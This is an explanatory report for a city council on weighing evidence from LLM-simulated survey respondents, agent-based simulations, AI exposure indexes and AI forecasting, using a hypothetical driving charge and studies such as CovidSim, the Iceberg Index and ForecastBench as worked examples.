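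They also tried using the human answers to train the model instead of correcting its simulated answers. With a fixed number of human answers, using most of them for the correction worked better.

Wei and Zhu ran a larger test, with 83 questions from two big American surveys and more than three million census records as the extra profiles. The best language-model predictions improved estimates of averages about as much as 3% more interviews would have. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier years of the same surveys did better, matching the gain from 7% to 12% more interviews. Hullman and colleagues describe another study, in which Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions.

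A 3% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, so the bottom row of the table is a more realistic guide for the council than the top row. Peng and colleagues' digital twins had an average correlation of 0.20, which supports the same conclusion.

Better models may raise these figures, but people with the same traits often give different answers, and a model given only those traits can't tell them apart. Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* illustrates this with the diet survey. Women in their late sixties with the same ethnicity, similar weight and no special diet reported eating from about 500 to about 2,500 calories in a day.

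Language models have an advantage over conventional models because they need no earlier answers to the question. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 real answers. Nobody has 1,000 earlier answers about this city's driving charge. But age and income predict health better than they predict most opinions, so the analyst shouldn't expect the same result for the charge.

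The council can compare the savings on interviews with the vendor's fee. If an extra interview costs $30, a correlation of 0.5 saves 127 interviews, or about $3,800. A correlation of 0.2 saves 16, or about $480, which may be less than the fee.

Hullman and colleagues ask whether someone who has collected enough human answers to correct a model would be just as happy with the human answers alone. In this example the council would be, because either estimate is enough to conclude that most residents support the charge. Support is between about 57% and 67% in the poll and between about 59% and 67% in the corrected estimate. The extra precision would matter in a closer case. If the estimate were 54.5%, the poll's margin of 4.9 points would leave a majority in doubt, but the corrected margin of 4.3 points would not.

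### Polls too small for a correction

A small town may be able to afford only 20 interviews, too few to measure a model's error well. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting the simulation as a fixed number of extra respondents, $r$, and averaging it with the real ones. The simulation's past accuracy determines $r$. If its average squared error on many past questions equals that of a random poll of 23 people, it counts as 23 respondents.

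Bang and colleagues tested 16 models. The best model's predictions were as informative as 23 respondents on 961 older survey questions, and the best on 250 poll questions from after the models' training were as informative as 49. When they pooled predictions with human answers in surveys they hadn't used to set the weights, 20 real respondents became as informative as 43, and 100 became as informative as 123. The town would therefore get a much better estimate for little money. For the city, the pooled figure would be (400 × 62 + 23 × 70) / 423, or 62.4%, and would be as informative as 423 interviews.

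Unlike prediction-powered inference, this shortcut relies on the model doing about as well on the new question as it did on old ones. For the best model, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the total squared error, and the town can't know in advance whether its question is one of them. The models were also less useful in places with a smaller online presence, including the African and Latin American countries surveyed.

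Such an average can easily give the simulation far too much weight. Hou and Wang work through a case where a human poll has a typical chance error of 5 points, and a simulation has a chance error of 1 point but a bias of 10. Setting the weights by chance error alone would give the simulation 96%, while the best weight, which also accounts for the bias, is 20%.

Buying simulations from more models doesn't replace human answers either. All 16 models together were as informative as 25 human respondents, and the best model alone was as informative as 23. When the best model was off by more than 5 points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between two vendors' simulations is weak evidence that either is right.

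### Subgroups and other questions

Correcting the citywide figure does not correct the figures for groups within the city. Suppose half of the 400 own cars, and the model overstates support by 12 points among owners but is accurate for everyone else. Its average error is 6 points, and subtracting 6 from both groups would leave support 6 points too high among owners and 6 points too low among the others. This could hide most of a real disagreement between the two groups.

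Each group needs its own correction, and small groups provide few human answers for estimating it. If the poll includes 20 night-shift workers and 62% of them support the charge, the margin of error is about 21 points. A correlation of 0.5 between simulated and human answers would cut it to about 19. Wei and Zhu warn that with so few respondents the correction can be unstable and the usual confidence intervals unreliable, so the true margin may be wider than 19 points.

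For estimates about groups, Bang and colleagues found it more useful to combine the real overall result with the model's estimate of the gap between the group and the whole population. If the model predicts 70% for the city and 56% for the outer districts, and the poll result for the city is 62%, the estimate for the outer districts is 62 + (56 − 70), or 48%. Any error the two predictions share cancels out.

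In their tests on American weekly polls, this arithmetic made the strongest model's predictions for a group as accurate as polling 116 of its members, up from 27. Putting the real overall result in the prompt raised that to 163. In these tests, a city would often have learned more about a group this way than from the 20 or 30 members in its own poll. But the method doesn't remove errors in the gap itself, which earlier tests found too wide for some systems and too narrow for others. The tests also covered only groups that pollsters report every week, such as age groups and parties, and not night-shift workers.

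A correction doesn't carry over to new questions. After the poll, the vendor might offer to ask its "corrected" residents about parking fees and bus lanes. The 6-point error was measured on the driving charge, and the model could be 10 points too low on parking. Real answers to some questions help a model predict others from the same survey, though. In Bang and colleagues' tests, the best model's predictions were as informative as answers from 31 respondents when the prompt contained no real answers, and from about 50 when it included the results of half the survey's questions.

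Even so, asking people directly was better. With an average of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and pooling their answers with the simulation was equivalent to surveying 81 people. Asking 100 people half the questions and simulating the rest was equivalent to surveying 72. If the council expects to need figures on parking and bus lanes, the city should put those questions in the poll, even if fewer people answer each one.

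### The European Medicines Agency's opinion

Regulators have already accepted a closely related method. In its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union, considered a company's proposal to use predictions in drug trials. A model trained on earlier patients predicts how each participant would do on a placebo. Doctors still treat and measure every participant, and who gets the drug is still random. Statisticians then adjust for the predictions when they compare the two groups, which removes some of the variation unrelated to the drug.

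The agency accepted this as a primary analysis for trials that measure a continuous outcome, such as a score on a cognitive test, because the estimate stays unbiased in large trials and the rate of false positives stays under control even if the model is poor. A poor model only makes the gain smaller. The same reasoning applies to the city's poll.

The conditions are as instructive as the approval:

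- The company must fix the prediction model before the trial and build it on independent data.
- It must measure the correlation between predictions and outcomes on data that it did not use for training.
- It should discount that correlation when it plans the size of the trial, by more if the validation was weak.
- The trial must still be large enough for its other purposes, such as finding side effects.
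- Statisticians should not use the same analysis to estimate effects in subgroups.

The discount can greatly reduce the saving in participants. A correlation of 0.4, about what the company reported for Alzheimer's disease, would allow a trial with 16% fewer participants. The company multiplied its correlation by 0.9, which reduces the saving to 13%. For a model developed and tested on the same data, it suggested a factor of 0.5, which would reduce the saving to 4%.

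A city that plans a smaller poll because of a vendor's promise runs the same risk. If it trusts a correlation of 0.5, it can interview about 303 people and expect the precision of 400 interviews. If the correlation turns out to be 0.2, it gets the precision of about 315, and the margin of error is 5.4 points instead of 4.8.

The opinion doesn't endorse any particular model or allow a company to count simulated patients as participants. It concerns trials in which every participant was real, which limits its relevance when a vendor cites it in support of a poll without respondents.

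Companies have also made little use of the approach since. The minutes of a May 2026 meeting between statisticians from the European regulators and EFSPI, a group of drug-industry statisticians, record that few submissions combine several measurements into one score in this way (EFSPI, 2026). The regulators disliked scores that nobody can interpret and doubted whether such adjustments should shrink trials, because a trial also has to show safety and results in subgroups. EFSPI replied that a score used only to improve precision has no obvious need to be interpretable. That is sound with regard to bias, but it doesn't address the concern about trial size. The regulators also reminded the group that each opinion covers one context of use, not the principle behind a method.

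## Testing simulations in which many agents interact

A city can correct a simulated survey by putting the same question to real people, but this doesn't work when the simulated people influence one another. Suppose the vendor now offers a simulated city of 50,000 drivers, who pay the charge or avoid it, complain to one another online and copy neighbours who have found free parking just outside the zone. The vendor reports that car trips into the centre will fall by 15%. No resident could tell a pollster whether that is right, because the total depends on what all the other drivers do, so the analyst has to test the simulation as a whole.

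### Feedback, and totals that many rules can produce

When agents interact, one agent's error becomes another agent's input. Suppose 10% of drivers would switch to the bus whatever anyone else did, and every 10 points of switching persuades another 5% by example. If $a$ is the share who switch unprompted and $b$ is the strength of imitation, the share who end up on the bus, $x$, settles where

$$x = a + bx, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

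With $a$ at 10% and $b$ at 0.5, $x$ is 20%. If $a$ is 2 points too high in the vendor's model, $x$ is 24%, which is 4 points too high. If $a$ is right but $b$ is 0.7 in the model, $x$ is 33%. Asking drivers one at a time what they would do might expose the error in $a$, but probably not the one in $b$.

Interaction can also shrink an error. When some drivers leave, the roads clear, and others return because the trip is faster. If that effect outweighs imitation and $b$ is −0.5, the 2-point error in $a$ becomes an error of about 1.3 points in $x$. The analyst therefore cannot apply a standard discount to simulations with interacting agents.

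Language models give some reason to worry about $b$. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, describe a simulation of the discussion site Reddit whose agents followed an early like or dislike more strongly than real users do.

The other difficulty is that very different rules can produce the same total. Two vendors' models might both reproduce the 15% fall in traffic that a neighbouring city recorded after introducing its own charge. In one model, drivers respond to the price, and most of those who stop driving have low incomes. In the other, drivers copy their colleagues, regardless of income. Exempting low-income drivers would remove most of the fall in the first model but change little in the second. Because both models reproduce the neighbouring city's result, that result can't help the council choose between them.

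A famous example is Thomas Schelling's model from the early 1970s, in which segregated neighbourhoods emerge from individuals' preferences about who lives next door. Larooij and Törnberg note that the model omits structural racism and redlining (lenders' refusal to serve certain districts), which can produce the same pattern. A city that took the model as the explanation might conclude that there was little for policy to fix.

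### Four checks, in order

The analyst should first check that the program does what its makers describe, because a bug can make later tests meaningless. Replication attempts on older agent-based models almost always failed, according to Larooij and Törnberg, and some published findings turned out to be software errors. The city can ask someone outside the firm to run the code on a different computer. It can also ask for runs with obvious answers, such as a charge of zero, which should leave traffic unchanged, or a charge of a thousand dollars a day, which should nearly empty the centre.

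The individual agents can be tested next, using the same comparisons with real people as for single synthetic respondents, but an interacting agent also has to react to other agents as a person would. The city could show a few hundred real drivers a neighbour's message about free parking, record how many say they would try it, and compare that with what the simulated drivers do after reading the same message.

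After that, the whole simulation has to reproduce data that its makers didn't use to build it. If the vendor adjusted the model until it matched last year's traffic counts, that match is no evidence that the model is accurate. A better test uses a past change, such as a three-month bridge closure. The vendor adds only the closure to the model, and the analyst compares the simulated traffic with the counts from those months. The council is buying a prediction about a change, and rules that produce the same traffic on an ordinary day often produce different traffic after a change.

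The last check, for sensitivity, measures how much the 15% changes when someone alters an assumption, rewrites a prompt or swaps the language model. A result that changes a lot is weak evidence, but a stable result may still be wrong, so this check can't replace the comparison with real data.

### CovidSim

The best-documented example of these checks involves CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London that uses no language models. It helped move the British government toward suppressing COVID-19 in March 2020. The model uses detailed population data to place simulated people in households, schools, universities and workplaces, where they infect one another according to fixed rules. Users can simulate closing schools, isolating the sick or reducing contacts, and compare the resulting numbers of deaths.

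Researchers at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, examined Imperial's simulation with colleagues in Britain and Poland. They reproduced Imperial's published results exactly with the original code, but only in one commercial cloud environment. The same code gave different results on a Linux machine.

The model has 940 inputs. According to CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, the researchers chose 60 of the most critical inputs after discussions with the Imperial team and varied them by up to 20%. They then took the 19 that mattered most and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. The table shows the typical spread of the inputs and of the predicted deaths, each as a share of its average.

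| Scenario | Spread of inputs | Spread of predicted deaths | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: closures begin at 60 new intensive-care cases a week | 20% | 61% | 3.1 times |
| Looser: closures begin at 400 | 20% | 39% | 2.0 times |

Imperial's report had given 8,700 deaths for the strict scenario. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost twice that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many deaths as the report. Three inputs explained about half of the variation in the strict scenario and two-thirds in the looser one: the time between being infected and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before sick people isolated.

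Britain's actual deaths were far higher than predicted under the strict scenario, and the looser scenario fitted them badly too, partly because the epidemic had started earlier than the model assumed. Varying the inputs was therefore not enough to produce a range of predictions that included the actual deaths. The remaining error came from the scenarios or the model's rules.

An official who sees only a single run can be misled. In the looser scenario, one run with Imperial's settings reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but the same model could reach that number in under 200 days with other reasonable inputs. A hospital planner would prepare very differently for those two dates.

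The government may still have been right to listen to Imperial. The report mainly concluded that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous, and it did not claim to predict the death count. Those conclusions could hold even if the totals were far off. But the 3,000 runs all used the same combination of measures, so they don't test whether the ranking of the measures would have held up.

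Imperial released the code, which made the study possible. CWI adds that some models in government briefings were not open. A council that buys a closed simulation should at least require the vendor by contract to run the variations that the city's analyst picks.

### Simulations built on language models

Anyone can read CovidSim's rules and list its inputs, but when a language model makes each agent's decisions, the rules it follows can't be written down and every sentence of the prompt becomes an input.

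*SocioVerse2* (2026) describes one of the largest systems of this kind. It can draw on about a billion persona records. A language model wrote many of them, though a buyer could easily mistake the figure for a billion people. The developers of another large persona set adjusted it one trait at a time, and state that it represents no real population. SocioVerse2 therefore makes its samples representative in a separate step called iterative proportional fitting. The software changes the agents' weights until the total for one trait, such as age, matches a target, then does the same for the next trait, and repeats the cycle until all the totals match.

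This procedure corrects the totals but keeps the original records' relationships between traits. Suppose half of the city's residents drive to the centre and half live near a frequent bus, but only 5% do both, since most people near a good bus use it. If the persona records combine the two traits at random, 25% of the simulated residents drive and live near a frequent bus. Both totals are already right, so the procedure changes nothing. The simulated city has five times as many drivers who could easily switch to the bus as the real one, so any simulated charge will probably look more effective than a real one would be.

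The developers compared their case studies with records such as observed opinion trends, census trends, past procurement results and market data. They say that claims about real-world cause and effect need further validation from outside the system. The vendor's 15% is such a claim. Testing against historical records also risks leakage.

Few projects have gone even that far. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg), the published version of the Amsterdam review, covers 35 studies found by March 2025. Fifteen relied only on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and some of those used a language model as the judge. Roughly half made some objective comparison with outside data, which is an improvement on older agent-based models. But these comparisons often didn't test the behaviour the researchers were studying.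 For example, researchers who wanted to know how a feed algorithm changes behaviour would test whether the agents' posts read like real posts, although the algorithm's effect depends on who shares what with whom.

Most of the 35 studies also relied on a single run, partly because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that one run of a 100-agent simulation costs $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025, and $100 with the larger GPT-4.1. Testing ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000 or $100,000. (Larooij and Törnberg give half a million dollars for the larger model, which doesn't match their own prices.) At the same rate per agent, one run of the vendor's 50,000 drivers would cost $2,500 with the cheapest model, so the analyst should ask how many runs the 15% is based on.

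Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these simulations may be most useful for early, exploratory work and have not yet been shown to produce findings. Anthis and colleagues also recommend the method for pilot and exploratory studies for now, but they think the obstacles can be overcome and expect wider use soon. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about the future, and neither gives a council much support for adopting a charge today based on a simulated city.

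### Rewriting the prompt

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an irrelevant change matters before and after agents interact. In the study, pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other nothing.

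The researchers described every agent as a strategic player who wanted the highest payoff, using either plain prose or a bulleted list with the same content. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version and 23.0% with the list. A researcher who had tried only one version could have concluded that the agents usually cooperate or that they usually don't, depending on the format.

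The same rewording shifted cooperation by 27 points on average when a GPT-5.2 agent played against simple programmed opponents, such as one that always cooperates, and by 75 points when two agents played each other. Interaction between agents also enlarged the effect by 46 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by 9 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Testing agents on their own would therefore have made the simulation look far more stable than it was for three of the four models.

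A game between two players is much simpler than a city, and newer models may be more stable. But the researchers found smaller effects of the same kind in a simulated social network of 100 agents, and the settings that mattered there changed from one paper to the next. The earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reported that showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts strengthened echo chambers, while changing how often agents were active made no significant difference. In the later paper, which used the same model, activity made a significant difference and the number of posts did not. The details of the two experiments probably differed, but an auditor who had used the earlier paper to decide what to check would still have picked the wrong setting.

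In the earlier paper, the team proposes that stronger claims need deeper audits. A simulation used only to suggest ideas needs a light audit, one used to explain why something happens needs a deeper one, and one used to support a claim about policy needs the deepest. Researchers should write down the claim and the planned changes in advance, test several values of each change, and use models from more than one company. The result is then labeled robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

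The labels separate changes that should affect a result from those that shouldn't. If the vendor's 15% holds only in districts where a bus comes every ten minutes, it is scope-limited, and the council has learned something about where the charge would work. If the 15% falls to 4% when the vendor rewrites the drivers' descriptions as lists, it is implementation-sensitive and should stay out of the briefing.

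Every method is sensitive to something, including polls and laboratory experiments, but pollsters and experimenters have routines for measuring and reporting that sensitivity. Buyers of simulations have only begun to ask for such routines.

### The Iceberg Index

In the autumn of 2025, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Oak Ridge National Laboratory and several other bodies published *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025). The paper represents 151 million American workers as agents in 923 occupations and about 3,000 counties, with more than 32,000 skills between them. The team also catalogued over 13,000 AI tools and built the platform to run on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The paper's headline figure, 11.7%, soon spread through state governments and the press.

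The figure is a share of wages. For each occupation, the researchers weight the required skills by importance and count a skill as exposed if tools exist that let a language model do the relevant tasks. They then multiply by wages and employment. For example, if 100 clerks each earn $48,000 and use four equally important skills, one of which an AI tool can perform, their exposure is 25%, or $1.2 million of their $4.8 million in wages. All 100 could still keep their jobs. For the whole country, the researchers put the exposed wages at about $1.2 trillion.

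The calculation of the 11.7% figure includes no interaction among the 151 million agents. Chopra and colleagues describe the figure as a baseline and leave the results of simulating adoption to future work. The formula they describe needs a table of occupations, skills and wages, which could fit in a large spreadsheet. The supercomputer may matter for later results, but it doesn't make this one more credible.

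The 11.7% also assumes that if AI can perform a skill in one occupation, it can perform the same skill in others, which Chopra and colleagues call an upper bound. Elsewhere they describe their estimates of immediate exposure as conservative, because they count only tools already on the market. They give no range for the figure, so a reader can't tell how far the two effects offset each other.

The figure depends heavily on how tools were matched to skills. A language model matched them using the tools' descriptions, and people reviewed the matches. The researchers set aside 300 occupations to test the matching but don't report how it scored. The paper also gives Ohio's index as 11.8% in one section and 11.34% in another, a small warning sign of the kind the first check should catch.

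Chopra and colleagues offer two main pieces of validation, and neither tests the 11.7% directly.

The first is that their skill profiles match 85% of the common moves that workers make between occupations. This is decent evidence that the profiles describe jobs well, though it doesn't show that AI can do the work. The paper's text defines the 85% as the share of common career moves that fall between occupations the team rates as similar, but a figure caption defines it as the share of similar pairs that workers actually move between. A system that rated every pair of occupations as similar would score 100% on the first measure and badly on the second.

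The other comparison is with Anthropic's data on where people use its Claude models. The team sorted the states into leading, middle and lagging groups on each measure, and 69% of them landed in the same group on both. If both rankings had 13 states at each end, as the paper's counts suggest, chance alone would produce about 37%, so the agreement is better than chance but moderate. However, the comparison concerns only the Surface Index, a smaller figure of 2.2% that covers technology jobs. In effect, it found that people use Claude more in states with many programmers. It did not test the administrative, financial and professional work that makes the 11.7% figure so much larger.

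Two of the paper's other arguments are even weaker. About 18% of states had more exposure than current use and 13% had less, which the team takes as a sign that the index leads adoption, but the difference is only two or three states. The team also concludes that governments need a new measure because income, unemployment and economic output each explain less than 5% of the variation in the index between states, but the same would be true of an index made of random numbers.

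State officials were involved in the index from the start. Its authors include DeAndrea Salvador of the North Carolina General Assembly and two people from Utah's Office of AI Policy. This probably made the index more useful to states, but it also means some of its first users were not independent judges of it. The authors described the index carefully. They compared it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows which areas are exposed but not when an earthquake will happen, and wrote that it does not predict job losses.

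Citing the MIT report, Fortune (2025) reported that Tennessee, North Carolina and Utah were already using the platform to study AI's possible effects on their workers and to help draw up state action plans. The article explained that the index was not designed to forecast specific layoffs, but its headline said AI could already replace nearly 12% of the workforce. Snelling's headline, *How AI is set to replace 11% of US jobs*, went further by presenting a share of wages as a share of jobs and describing what AI could do as if it were about to happen. The trade publication TechInformed correctly reported that 11.7% of wage value was technically exposed and that this was not a forecast of layoffs.

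A legislative clerk could therefore accept the narrower claim that, by one upper-bound estimate, existing AI tools can perform skills that account for 11.7% of American wages. That estimate might help a state decide which counties to survey first, but it would be poor evidence for how many people to retrain, since that depends on how exposure to AI turns into lost or changed jobs. Fortune cites separate MIT research which found that exposure to AI between 2010 and 2023 didn't lead to broad net job losses, although most of that period came before the tools in the index.

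The states could now run the test that was impossible in 2025. They could compare each state's published index with its adoption of AI in offices and its hiring of office workers since then, and see whether the states with the highest exposure changed first. Asking a chatbot to project job losses instead would add another untested prediction.

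## Scoring forecasts, and judging projections that cannot be scored

The Iceberg Index gives no date by which anything should happen, so no later event can prove it wrong. Forecasts with a date and a clear outcome are easier to judge. If the city's vendor puts the chance that voters approve the driving charge in November at 70%, everyone will know by December whether they did. But one result can't show whether 70% was a good forecast, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen about three times in ten. The analyst has to look at many of the vendor's forecasts together.

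### The Brier score and the base rate

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each question, take the gap between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then square the gaps and average them:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. For five earlier ballot measures, the vendor's record might look like this:

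| Measure | Forecast that it passes | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit bond | 90% | Passed | 0.01 |
| School levy | 80% | Passed | 0.04 |
| Park bond | 70% | Passed | 0.09 |
| Stadium tax | 30% | Failed | 0.09 |
| Rent cap | 60% | Failed | 0.36 |

The average is 0.59 / 5, or 0.118. The rent cap accounts for more than half of the total because squaring gives large misses extra weight.

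A score means little until the analyst compares it with the score from always forecasting the base rate, which is how often such events happen. If 75% of the city's past measures passed, answering 75% every time would have scored about 0.26 on these five, so the vendor did much better. In a legislature where 4% of bills become law, though, answering 4% for every bill scores about 0.038. A company that advertises a Brier score of 0.05 on those bills would look far better than the city's vendor, but it would have done worse than someone who answered 4% every time. Scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, so a buyer should always ask what score forecasting the base rate would have produced on the same questions.

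The 4% rule also shows the limits of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The rule is perfectly calibrated, but a committee can't use it to work out which bill will pass. A useful forecaster has to be calibrated and also give higher probabilities to the events that happen, and the Brier score rewards both.

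Testing calibration takes many forecasts. Out of 20 forecasts at 70%, anything from 10 to 18 successes is consistent with good calibration, and a vendor whose 70% forecasts come true only 55% of the time would usually land in that range too. With 200 such forecasts, the range is about 127 to 153, and the weaker vendor would have around 110 successes. If a long enough record shows that events the vendor rated at 70% happened 55% of the time, the council should use 55% in place of a 70% forecast for the November vote.

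### Language models against expert forecasters

By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as accurately as the best people. The main evidence is ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate on many earlier questions. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes two types of question. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event. "Dataset" questions are generated automatically from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

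Large language models used to forecast clearly worse than superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the difference at 0.017 and extrapolated that it would vanish around November 2026. The gap probably closed a few months sooner. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first to beat the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

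The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, and the newest models have answered none of the same ones. To compare the two groups, the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions, an extrapolation that it says becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

The other concerns the market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, points out that forecasters on these questions receive the current market price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. Their equal scores may therefore partly mean that both stayed near a good price. The city's referendum has no liquid market, so the vendor's system would have to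 forecast it without a market price.

Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, disputes the claims of parity and has an obvious interest in the answer. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports scores on market questions of about 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. Those figures predate the July results. The company's objection that early rankings change is more likely to hold up. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one did in April, after more questions had resolved.

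The forecasting site Metaculus tests bots against experts whose answers the bots can't see. In spring 2026, it set a team of the best-performing bots against ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. It scores the bots by comparing the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcomes. The bots averaged −1.25, too close to zero to call a winner. A year earlier, in a tournament with 54 bot-makers and a similar panel of ten professionals, the bots' score was −20.03. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of about 41% where the professionals gave it 50%.

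Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot on the shared questions. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team. Teams of two to ten strong bots scored around −2, but adding dozens of weaker bots lowered the score. The bots did worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) than on numerical ones (+3.47), though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. A referendum is a yes-or-no question, so the analyst should ask how the vendor's system has done on those.

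These results come from elaborate systems that split a question into parts, search the news repeatedly and combine many answers. Metaculus also ran 65 simpler bots, which gave each model some news and one fixed prompt. Only one reached the top 20, and it used GPT-5.1, already an old model. An aide who types the referendum question into a chatbot is using something closer to the simple bots, and can't cite Cassi's record as evidence that the answer is accurate.

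### How a forecasting test can leak

ForecastBench and Metaculus use questions about events that haven't happened yet. A vendor that wants results quickly will prefer a backtest, in which the system forecasts past events while its developers try to keep the outcomes hidden from it.

It is hard to hide the outcomes from a model in a backtest. The makers may be vague about when the model's training data ends. A search engine can file an article under the wrong date, or a newspaper can update an old page after the event, so a search limited to "before 1 June" may return something written in July. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a backtest run before 2030 contains only resolved questions, it can include "Will the city introduce a driving charge before 2030?" only if the answer is yes.

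A little leakage can spoil a close comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses, describes a backtest in which a system scored 0.108, slightly better than the superforecaster median of 0.111. The system's developers found leakage in 1.65% of the search results. If the system read 50 results for each question and the leaks were spread evenly, more than half of the questions would have had at least one. Most leaks probably gave away little. But if the system learned the answers to three questions in every hundred, that would account for its lead of 0.003.

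The fix requires only time. The vendor can file its forecasts with the city clerk before the events, as it did with its survey predictions, and wait for the outcomes.

### Checks that need no outcome

A council can also catch some bad forecasts before the outcome is known, because probabilities have to be consistent with each other. The chance that voters approve the charge and the chance that they reject it must add up to 100%. The chance that the charge starts by June can't exceed the chance that it starts by December, and the chance that it is approved and running within a year can't exceed the chance that it is approved.

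Language models answer each question separately, so their answers can be inconsistent. If the vendor's system gives 70% to approval in one run and 45% to rejection in another, the two add up to 115%. Subtracting 7.5 points from each before the vote, to get 62.5% and 37.5%, lowers the combined squared error whatever the outcome. The error falls from 0.293 to 0.281 if the proposal is approved and from 0.793 to 0.781 if it is rejected.

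A large inconsistency in a system's forecasts is good evidence that it isn't reasoning carefully about the question, but consistency is only weak evidence that it is. A system that gave every referendum a 62.5% chance of passing and a 37.5% chance of failing would be perfectly consistent without using any information about the individual referendums.

### "If the charge passes" and "because of the charge"

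Lobbyists often present conditional forecasts, such as "if voters approve the charge, there is a 78% chance that traffic will fall by a tenth". Such a forecast describes only what tends to accompany approval, which may include other things that reduce traffic, but listeners take it as a claim about the effect of the charge.

Fuel prices are one candidate, because when fuel is expensive, people drive less even without a charge, and those who have already switched to the bus are more willing to vote for one. In the invented figures below, expensive and cheap fuel are equally likely.

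| | Voters approve | Traffic falls by a tenth with the charge | Traffic falls by a tenth without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive fuel | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Cheap fuel | 20% | 30% | 20% |

The charge raises the chance of the fall by 10 points whether fuel is expensive or cheap. But four out of five approvals happen when fuel is expensive, compared with one in five rejections. The chance of the fall is therefore 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30, or 78%, given approval, and 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20, or 32%, given rejection. Most of this 46-point gap comes from the fuel price. Even if both forecasts were perfectly calibrated, a council that treated the gap as the charge's effect would overestimate that effect nearly fivefold.

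The analyst can narrow the gap by including in the question everything the council will know on the day of the vote. Once the question states the fuel price, the two forecasts differ by the correct 10 points. The difference still includes the effects of any causes that nobody thought to mention, and scoring won't reveal them because the city will see traffic only with the charge or only without it. A claim that the charge *causes* the fall needs causal evidence, such as a trial or a comparison with similar cities.

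### The Senate staff report and its 97 million jobs

Some projections cover a period so long that the decision will come well before the result. On 6 October 2025, the minority staff of the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, working for Senator Bernie Sanders, published an estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. Their report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, describes the method on a single page.

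The staff started with O*NET, the federal government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. It lists 15,638 tasks across 774 occupations and marks each task as core or supplemental. The staff asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 whether each task could be automated in the next ten years, with four possible grades of not at all, with a human in the loop, partially, or fully. The question covered robots and other machines as well as language models. The staff counted core tasks double, combined the grades into a score for each occupation, converted the score to a percentage of employees displaced, and multiplied that by the number of people who held the job in 2023. The estimated total across all occupations was 97 million displaced employees.

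The published description doesn't give the point value of each grade or the rule that turned scores into percentages, and the total depends on both. For example, suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, four core tasks and two supplemental ones. GPT-4.1 grades one core task as fully automatable, two as partially automatable and one as needing a human in the loop, and neither supplemental task as automatable. If the grades are worth 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, from not automatable to fully automatable, the score is 53%, or about 53,000 jobs. If only full automation eliminates jobs, the same ratings give 20%, or 20,000 jobs. A reader can't tell which calculation is closer to the staff's. The staff also report no prompt, no repeat runs and no comparison with human ratings.

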